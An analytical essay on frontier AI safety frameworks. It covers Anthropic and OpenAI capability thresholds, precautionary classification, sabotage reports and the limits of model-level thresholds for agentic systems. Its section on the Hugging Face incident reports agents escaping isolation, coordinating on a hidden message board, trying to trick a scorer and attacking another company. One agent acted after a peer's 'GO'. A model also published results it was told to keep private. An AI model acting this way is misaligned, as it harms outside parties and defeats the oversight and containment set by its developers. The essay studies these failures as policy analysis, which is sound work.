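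Finally, a developer can rewrite the threshold. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, from mid-2026, narrowed the novel weapons threshold to models that can stand in for rare expert talent. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that this is strictly harder to reach, since other abilities that would help a weapons programme no longer count. He adds that Anthropic called the change a clarification when it released the model, but a revision in the policy itself. A rewrite is not suspicious in itself, since it can correct a bad proxy. But if a model is close to the old threshold, a rewrite can remove the borderline case without anyone learning more about the model.

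### Sabotage reports for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic's 2025 policy required an affirmative case for any model that reached AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. To practise before it needed such a case, Anthropic finished a pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025 and had METR and an internal team review it (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic had already determined that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so the report was "not currently load-bearing" under the policy.

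In November 2025 Anthropic published its *system card* for Claude Opus 4.5, a document describing the model and its safety tests. Anthropic judged the model to be below the AI R&D-4 threshold but found that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder. It therefore promised sabotage reports for later frontier models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5.

This promise also has a threshold, but it is easier to apply. Anthropic can give a new model and Opus 4.5 the same tests to decide whether the new one clearly exceeds Opus 4.5, whereas to decide whether a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, it has to compare the model with a person across months of varied work. "Clearly" and "frontier" are still vague. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 left out the word "frontier" when it repeated the promise, which would have extended the duty to small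 models. The company corrected this within days.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and again judged it to be below the AI R&D-4 threshold. None of the 16 people who answered an internal survey thought that better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They pointed to weaknesses such as managing a week-long task alone and understanding an organisation's priorities. These weaknesses are specific and relevant, but the survey was small. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, as many as about 17 per cent of all such staff could have answered "yes", at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05).

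Anthropic published the sabotage report on 10 February to avoid relying on such subjective assessments alone. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible". The report covers only harm that comes mainly from the model's own actions, not deliberate misuse by people. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version, and Anthropic sent METR a revised one on 3 March.

A report like this addresses a more useful question than the threshold does: how much damage a model could do given the company's precautions, rather than whether it matches a junior employee. Its weakness is that a written argument has no pass mark. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but wrote that the company's process was "breaking down" and not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

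Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4 on 24 February, two weeks after it published the report. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. The new threshold for automated research is far higher. A model that could do every entry-level research job, and nothing harder, would have crossed the old threshold but might not cross the new one. After the change, it no longer mattered in practice whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold, and no one had answered that question more confidently by then.

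There is also a good argument for the rewrite. The new policy requires Risk Reports covering all of Anthropic's deployed models, so the duty to argue in writing that the models are safe no longer depends on a subjective finding about any one of them. But the company gave up a threshold set at a level of ability that its models were about to reach.

### The twofold test, from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.2

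Anthropic has since assessed whether new models can replace its research staff and whether they have doubled the pace of progress. The table summarises Anthropic's conclusions for Claude Opus 5, those in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and those Zinner reports for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Replacing research staff | Doubling the pace of progress |
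|---|---|---|---|
| July | Opus 5 | Not close | Not crossed |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Well below human researchers | Effect "in line with current trends" |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Far from it | No sustained twofold acceleration due to AI in internal measures |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Does not seem close | Not met, but the assessment is "uncertain" |

The conclusion about replacing staff hardly changes, but the one about pace becomes less certain. Even if Mythos 5.1 speeds up research in line with current trends, it may not be below the threshold, because the trend itself may be accelerating. Anthropic reported that its measures did not show a doubling for Opus 5.5, but measures this imprecise could easily miss a real one.

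Both September cards cite outside testing that supported Anthropic's assessment. After seeing far more internal data, METR thought even the mid-July models had plausibly crossed what it calls an "early warning threshold". According to Zinner, however, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

thezvi objects more strongly to the finding on Mythos 5.2. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration concerned Anthropic's newest internal model, and Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the one before it. Because he considers the two reasonably close in capability, he does not see how Anthropic could say with confidence that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. Anthropic did call its assessment uncertain, and a model can contribute less than the whole of a company's acceleration. But if uncertainty were enough for a precautionary classification,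 as it has been at OpenAI, Mythos 5.2 would have qualified.

One day later, in the prospectus it gave investors before its share sale, Anthropic declared the threshold met for the company as a whole, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner traces how the prospectus's wording changed. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred.

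Acting on expectations makes sense because the research behind a new model is already finished by the time its benchmark scores show faster progress. But in the filing, Anthropic does not specify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Anthropic also had METR redact material that included forecasts for future models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat. In the filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

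### OpenAI's classifications, up to Astra

As a precaution, OpenAI regularly treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has done this "even in the absence of direct evidence". OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

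An early case was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI released it in July 2025 and treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had published its plans for stronger safeguards in June, as its models approached the High threshold.

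In February 2026 OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. Again it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI can still release a model classified as High. In cybersecurity, the classification requires stronger protection against theft, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

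A Critical classification is much more burdensome, because the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments.

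The Critical threshold for cybersecurity depends on what a model can do autonomously. A model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets "given only a high level desired goal". A model that found the same flaws but needed an expert to choose each step would meet neither condition.

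On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company designated Astra its first Critical model. It now had direct evidence of what the model could do:

- Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known vulnerabilities.
- In case Astra had seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
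- In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence, but OpenAI still had to use judgement. The threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, but the expert assessments covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI also paraphrased the autonomy condition as working "without a person guiding each step", which is slightly weaker than working without human intervention. For example, an engineer who restarts a stuck program once a day intervenes but does not guide each step.

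### What OpenAI halted

On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new requirements, while a significant number of other workloads were still paused. It had also stopped *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, four days before OpenAI designated Astra as Critical.

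Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. That fairly describes what the company did, but the framework uses the word "halt".

OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt begins when a model reaches Critical, and that in August it knew only that Astra might have. It could also argue that the duty ends once it has specified adequate safeguards, which it claimed to have done by the time of the designation. Together, these arguments would mean that the duty never applied. The first is hard to reconcile with the practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when a crossing cannot be ruled out. If OpenAI had applied that practice in full, it would have halted all work on Astra on 7 August and resumed only when the new standard was ready. It was still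 defining parts of that standard over the following weeks.

The partial pause was still a burden for OpenAI. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) that it monitors. Some of this burden would have arisen even without Astra, because OpenAI introduced the two-week pause after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Astra was not involved in that incident.

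By November OpenAI had made its precautions less dependent on capability levels. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model has to pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A borderline result matters less under this system because a model faces the reviews whichever side of a threshold it is on.

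### OpenAI's models and self-improvement

OpenAI has been slower to raise its classification for AI self-improvement. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity but judged that it did not reach High for self-improvement. METR later concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical level. In its August and September posts on Astra, OpenAI classified the model only on cybersecurity. The Indian Express reports, however, that the company says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

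A High classification for self-improvement would change little in practice. The only safeguard the framework requires for it is security that meets the High standard, which models rated High in biology or cybersecurity already need. OpenAI therefore has little to lose by choosing the higher classification, and the main benefit would be an earlier warning to the public. The Critical level matters much more because it would require the company to halt development.

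### When precaution is worth its cost

A simple decision rule shows when upward classification makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. Let *C* be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and *L* the loss from missing a crossing when safeguards would have prevented that loss. A developer that classifies upward makes a mistake only if the model has not crossed, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. A developer that does not classify upward makes a mistake only if the model has crossed, so its expected cost is *p* × *L*. Upward classification is cheaper when

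(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If *L* is twenty times *C*, the break-even probability is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The developer should apply the safeguards if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is higher than that, even though it very probably has not. If *L* and *C* were equal, the developer should apply them only if the model had more likely than not crossed it.

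The rule works only if the developer can estimate *p* and measure *C* and *L* on one scale, which is difficult when one is a delayed product and the other is many deaths. *L* counts only harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent only half of the harm, *L* falls to ten times *C* and the break-even point rises to about 9 per cent. The rule also assumes that a loss twice as large is exactly twice as bad, and it leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence.

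Test results change *p*, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose a developer initially sets *p* at 20 per cent, and the model then fails a rule-out evaluation. With good elicitation, a model above the threshold would fail this test 10 per cent of the time and a model below it 80 per cent of the time. The failure lowers *p* to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.64), or about 3 per cent, and the developer can leave the classification as it is. With poor elicitation, a model above the threshold might fail 30 per cent of the time. The failure then lowers *p* only to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.64), or almost 9 per cent, which is too high to justify leaving the safeguards off.

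The calculation also explains why a lighter duty can be better than requiring full safeguards or none. If *L* is still twenty times *C*, and a partial pause costs a quarter as much as full safeguards and prevents 80 per cent of the loss, the partial pause has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between about 1.5 and 16 per cent. OpenAI's conduct in August might be defensible on these grounds, though its own framework does not provide for a partial halt.

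METR estimated a 1.9-fold pace, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is at least 2, as Anthropic's threshold requires. Anthropic's other conditions, such as AI being a substantial cause, make a crossing less likely, but even if they halved the probability, it would be about four times the 5 per cent break-even point.

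### Whether precaution empties the threshold of meaning

If a developer labels a model High whenever it cannot rule High out, outsiders can no longer tell from the label what the model can do. Every later model may also get the label, since each is usually at least as capable as the one before, and the threshold would then no longer distinguish between new models.

A developer can use a classification to decide a model's safeguards without claiming that the model has the capability in question. Anthropic, for example, writes that it will "treat" Opus 5.5 as having the lower of its two levels of capability for chemical and biological weapons. A classification is misleading only if the developer doesn't say whether it is a precaution or a finding. OpenAI made the difference clear with Astra by announcing in August that it could not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold, and in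 September that it did.

A precautionary rule still has a cut-off. A developer that uses the 5 per cent rule will leave a model unclassified if the probability that it crosses the threshold is 1 per cent. The phrase "cannot rule out" is as vague as the terms that thresholds are supposed to replace, because nobody can strictly rule out anything about a model's abilities. Without a stated probability, two developers with the same evidence could classify a model differently and both claim to be cautious.

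The objection is stronger once tests are saturated. If no test can put an upper limit on a model's ability, *p* may never fall below the break-even point, in which case every new model will receive the higher classification whatever its results. Reaching the threshold then means only that testing has stopped being informative. That may still be a reason for safeguards, but it is not evidence of a new danger.

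### Developers as judges of their own models

Developers estimate *p*, *C* and *L* themselves. A company bears most of the cost of needless safeguards, through delays and lost sales, but a catastrophe would mainly harm other people. Suppose that *L* is twenty times *C* for society, but the company would bear only a tenth of that loss. For the company, *L* is then twice *C*, and the break-even probability is 33 per cent instead of 5 per cent. A company reasoning honestly from its own interests could therefore leave most borderline models unclassified.

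*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI should not certify itself. It lists outside testers who examined biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but none who examined self-improvement. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol partly fills this gap. The post also criticizes OpenAI's framework for never defining the safeguards a Critical model needs. This omission later mattered for Astra, because OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged that it had met it within 25 days of first suggesting that the model might be Critical.

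Developers can reply that they have put models in higher risk categories against their commercial interests. OpenAI accepted delays to Astra, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met a threshold meant to signal danger. This is evidence of good faith, but it is weaker than it looks, because a Critical classification also advertises a powerful product, and companies that mislead investors in a prospectus face legal liability. Misleading statements in a system card carry less legal risk. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

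One argument for letting developers decide is that they have information outsiders lack, including unreleased models and records of how staff use them. An independent body without that access would often make worse decisions. But this is a reason to give evaluators access, not to leave the decision to the company. METR, for example, had extensive access at Anthropic but no power to overrule the company.

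To leave less to judgement, the post suggests a fixed rule that development would halt once a model's 50 per cent time horizon passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. METR's current tests cannot measure a horizon anywhere near that long, and their results can depend heavily on how testers score cheating by the model. An independent judge would therefore face the same borderline cases as the company, but would not share its reasons to favour one answer.

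Developers could make their decisions easier to check by committing in advance to the evidence that would settle them. OpenAI could state the probability at which it considers a threshold ruled out. Anthropic has published the factor of 2 in its acceleration test, but it does not appear to have said how probable a doubling must be before it "expects" one.

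## Systems that the thresholds miss

A developer can classify every model correctly and still run a highly autonomous system that has crossed no autonomy threshold. Developers mostly classify models, but the system that acts also includes tools, permissions and sometimes thousands of copies of the model. Any of these can change after testing. A model can also do harm inside the company before anyone considers releasing it. The most serious known case happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

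### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not intend to release.

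Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

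Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve legitimately. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

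The investigation had limits. The reviewers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, as Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, notes in a summary with the same title. The evidence about those safeguards therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

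In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, the day after the message board appeared, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in AI self-improvement. Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity that Greenblatt and his colleagues examined. OpenAI does not say in its August summary how it had classified the internal model that accounted for most of the rest. OpenAI had made long-range autonomy a research category, which has no threshold, so neither model could have crossed one.

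### Tools added after testing

*Scaffolding* is software around a model that connects it to tools, stores its notes or makes it check its work. Someone can add it after the developer has finished testing the model. Neilon (2024) pointed out in *From Crisis to Control* that people had already drawn new capabilities from released models with scaffolding, better prompts and connections to other systems, and concluded that pre-release tests may significantly underestimate what a model can do.

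Scaffolding that helps only a little at each step can greatly increase a model's success rate on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model completes each with a probability of 90 per cent. It finishes the whole task about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). If new scaffolding reliably detects a failed step and lets the model try once more, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the whole task about 82 per cent (0.99^20). The system would exceed a threshold set at 50 per cent, even though nobody had retrained the model.

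The surrounding software can also make a system safer. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. The rate of attacks could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. Although this changes the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities, it shows that testing the model alone can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

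OpenAI partly allows for this by describing its threshold for Critical cybersecurity capability in terms of what a model can do "with the right tools and access". Testers still have to guess which tools are right, and they can only try tools that already exist.

### Agents working together

METR found that the agents in the July incident reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this coordinator, either directly or through other agents.

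Sharing information makes a rare success much more valuable. Suppose each agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of discovering a useful method. A test of one agent will almost certainly find nothing, but the chance that at least one of 700 independent agents succeeds is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.995^700). If the agents cannot communicate, only the successful ones benefit. If they can, one message can give the method to all 700.

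A group can also change how its members behave. One agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. It continued after another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO" on the board. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. An agent that respects its limits when tested alone may therefore fail to do so in a group.

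OpenAI has since added tests for this weakness. Its *How we measure alignment* describes evaluations of the GPT-6.2 models that check whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. These evaluations measure how agents tend to behave, so they don't establish how much a thousand agents could achieve together. Measuring that would require running a thousand agents, possibly for days, in an environment secure enough to contain whatever they discovered.

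### Moderate ability with broad permissions

An agent with enough access can do damage without exceptional ability. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, called dots, that have their own computers. Users connect a dot to their apps, give it goals and define what it can do on its own. OpenAI adds a separate check before a dot acts. An agent connected to email, private files and a payment account could send a confidential document to the wrong person or pay a fraudulent invoice without expert skill. A scale based on permissions would account for this access, unlike a capability threshold.

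Small errors add up when many people use the same agent. If a million agents each take 50 consequential actions a day, and one action in 100,000 is a harmful mistake, they will make 500 harmful mistakes a day. Safety frameworks mostly ignore such losses on purpose, because their thresholds are for catastrophes. That is reasonable if the mistakes are independent, since ordinary product liability and consumer law can deal with them, but less so if many agents could fail at once. Copies of one model are likely to share a weakness, so one malicious web page could mislead them all.

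### Use inside the developer

In the same week that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, it reported that it had withdrawn another unreleased model. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, this model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and published them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares such incidents to a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

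Transformer also discusses dangers that would be harder to notice. Researchers often use versions of a model that lack the public version's safeguards, and a malicious employee could exploit those versions. Models also write much of the code that companies use to build later models, so a misaligned model could alter experiments or hide inconvenient results without breaking into any system.

Safeguards that begin at release come too late to prevent either kind of harm, but OpenAI generally requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The exception is cybersecurity, where the High level requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Running tens of thousands of agents is large-scale use in any ordinary sense, but OpenAI could argue that an evaluation in an isolated environment is testing rather than use.

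### Whether an autonomy threshold would have helped

Restoring OpenAI's old Model Autonomy category would probably not have prevented the incident, because it required OpenAI to stop development, including testing, only at the Critical level. The July agents broke into other computers, but that does not show that they could copy themselves out of the company or support themselves profitably elsewhere.

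A threshold would also have applied too late. OpenAI ran the tests to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they needed for deployment, so the agents did the damage before the results could lead to a higher classification. A test of autonomy that has to be dangerous to be informative would need strong containment from the start.

A well-designed threshold could have used evidence that OpenAI already had from earlier training. Agents first left messages for one another on 12 May and first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 5 July the security team opened an incident and then removed the message board while repairing the affected service, but the leaders did not realise what the board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to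 act on others. A threshold might have given the internal team a reason to escalate its findings in May. But clear rules about who must respond to an escape could have done the same without requiring anyone to decide how autonomous the model was.

More direct evidence suggests that the failure lay in containment and monitoring. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but not of the models in these tests. It later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI had studied the incident and improved its monitoring to catch that type of behaviour, so unfamiliar behaviour might go unnoticed for longer.

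Better containment would still have left a model inclined to break out. OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company found that one training run had reinforced increasingly complex cheating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to establish whether specific training runs cause such behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would work, and that this could take months.

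California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. If a court accepts that number, it will be harder to attribute the July events to one badly secured test.

### Safeguards based on stage and access

In August OpenAI wrote that it adapts safeguards to a model's operating environment and level of risk as well as its capabilities. In its November account, it organised these safeguards into three stages. The table follows the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

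| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Everyday work by staff, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

During research, OpenAI keeps training off the internet and monitors everything its frontier models generate. It does not yet rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm at this stage. The controls are strict partly because research can involve much larger systems than the public uses, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI combined to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. In internal deployment, a model can reach the internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure. OpenAI considers this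 a major change in risk, even though the model is the same.

OpenAI can now stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, but the order may come much later than the alert. When a model in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity after its most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Either this alert did not count as one of the most severe or staff did not follow the rule.

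Anthropic also has two rules that depend on how a model is used. If it uses an internal model for large-scale autonomous research, it must report on the model's risks without waiting for a public release. It must also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The reporting rule could bring a dangerous use to public attention, while OpenAI's controls are meant to prevent or interrupt the harm. The reporting rule might not have covered the July tests, because those agents were taking an evaluation and not doing research for the company. "Large-scale" and "autonomous" also have borderline cases.

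### Who is responsible for a modified model or an agent

Under the EU's AI Act, the original developer of a general-purpose model is its provider, but a company that modifies the model can become a provider too. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

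Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, and a second company uses another 10^23 to train it to work unattended for days. The second company would become the provider of the modified model only if it used more than 2 × 10^24 operations, so it is far below the threshold, however much the change increases the model's autonomy. Adding tools, memory or a system for coordinating agents uses no training compute, so it can never meet the threshold. A company that does meet the threshold usually has duties only for its modification, but if the original model had systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

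The company that builds an agent around someone else's model is the provider of an AI system, and the business that uses the agent is normally its deployer. Their duties depend largely on what the agent is used for, as with any AI system. A business that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes over the provider's duties.

If the underlying model is below the 10^25 presumption and the Commission has not designated it, its developer has documentation and copyright duties but need not assess systemic risks. Neither must the company that builds an agent on the model. A software agent with broad access to company networks could therefore reach customers even though the Act requires no one to assess the risk of losing control of it. The Commission could designate the model because of its autonomy or access to tools, but only after it becomes aware of the problem.

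The Act is also weak on internal use, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. A research model that its developer never means to release may therefore stay outside the Act. California's SB 53 covers internal use better. It requires large frontier developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but this duty still depends on training compute. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so the company can apply it to models that these laws leave out.

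### More thresholds or rules about access

One remedy is to add thresholds. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. If all developers had to meet the same standard, a cautious company would not fall behind by pausing.

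OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity cannot capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It would also miss the effects of extra tools, more agents and wider permissions, since none of these changes the model's perplexity.

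Thresholds for whole systems would be more relevant but would require many evaluations. Ten optional tools can form 1,024 combinations (2^10), and testing each with groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would take 4,096 of them. A developer could test only the most powerful combinations, but would have to repeat the work whenever someone added a better tool.

The alternative is to attach duties to access and use. Connecting an agent to the internet or running a thousand copies of it would then require monitoring, regardless of the model's test scores. Engineers can check these conditions quickly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover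 only this training, not internal or external deployment.

Rules of this kind also burden developers of harmless models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* lists additional computing power, tighter infrastructure and slower training among the drawbacks of containment. Outsiders can't easily check what access a company gives its internal models. OpenAI has agreed to let four organisations, including METR, examine its systems from the inside, which would help if they can publish what they find.

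A more serious weakness is that agents may obtain access that nobody gave them. The July agents were not granted general internet access or a way to communicate, so a rule based only on granted permissions might have required very light safeguards. The rule has to account for the access a model could gain for itself, which depends on its capabilities. Access rules also specify how to run a model safely, but they don't specify when a model is too dangerous to run at all, which a capability threshold can do.

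The better remedy is therefore to combine the two, as OpenAI began to do in August. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in Astra's class, it requires this monitoring for all tool use. Someone still has to judge whether a new model is as capable as Sol, but comparing two models on the same tests is much easier than deciding whether either is autonomous. If this rule had been in force in July, it would at least have required monitoring of Sol's agents, and very probably of the internal model's agents too.

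## Whether a stipulated threshold settles which systems are agents

OpenAI's staff can apply its monitoring rule, which covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, without deciding whether a model is an agent. A statute could instead define an "agent", for example as any AI system that takes more than 100 actions between one human approval and the next. Because the word is vague, legislators could choose a different number without making a factual mistake. The definition would settle who has duties under the statute. Whether it would also describe a real difference between a system that takes 101 actions and one that takes 99 depends on what agency is, and there are three main accounts of that.

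### Agency as a useful interpretation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. As the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* explains, people take a physical stance towards the weather, relying on the laws of physics, and a design stance towards a computer, assuming it will do what it was built for. In the *intentional stance*, they treat something as having goals and beliefs and acting rationally on them. Dennett sometimes extends this stance even to a thermostat. Accurate predictions justify the stance, and *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) quotes Dennett's view that its success is "settled pragmatically", whether or not the object really has beliefs.

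*Grokking the Intentional Stance* takes Dennett to mean that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, though there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour. It recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat future AI systems as agents, given the information available, instead of debating whether they will "be agents".

A chatbot that searches the web before it answers is a borderline case. Someone who assumes that it is trying to find last year's inflation rate can predict that it will rephrase a search that returns nothing useful. Nobody could predict that from its billions of weights. The intentional stance is therefore useful here, though less so than for a coding assistant that works overnight, whose hundreds of steps make little sense without a goal. For a chatbot that matches keywords to prepared replies,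 the list of keywords is a better guide to its behavior than an assumed goal. The stance becomes gradually more useful across these systems, so on Dennett's account agency does not begin at any particular point.

### Agency as a causal property

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a criterion that experiments can test. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock just the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow very well, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

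In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter then changes *q* to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse seeking the cheese will start going left once it has had enough trials to notice. It should also go left if *q* stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25. A clockwork mouse that always turns right does just as well at first, but it keeps turning right after either change.

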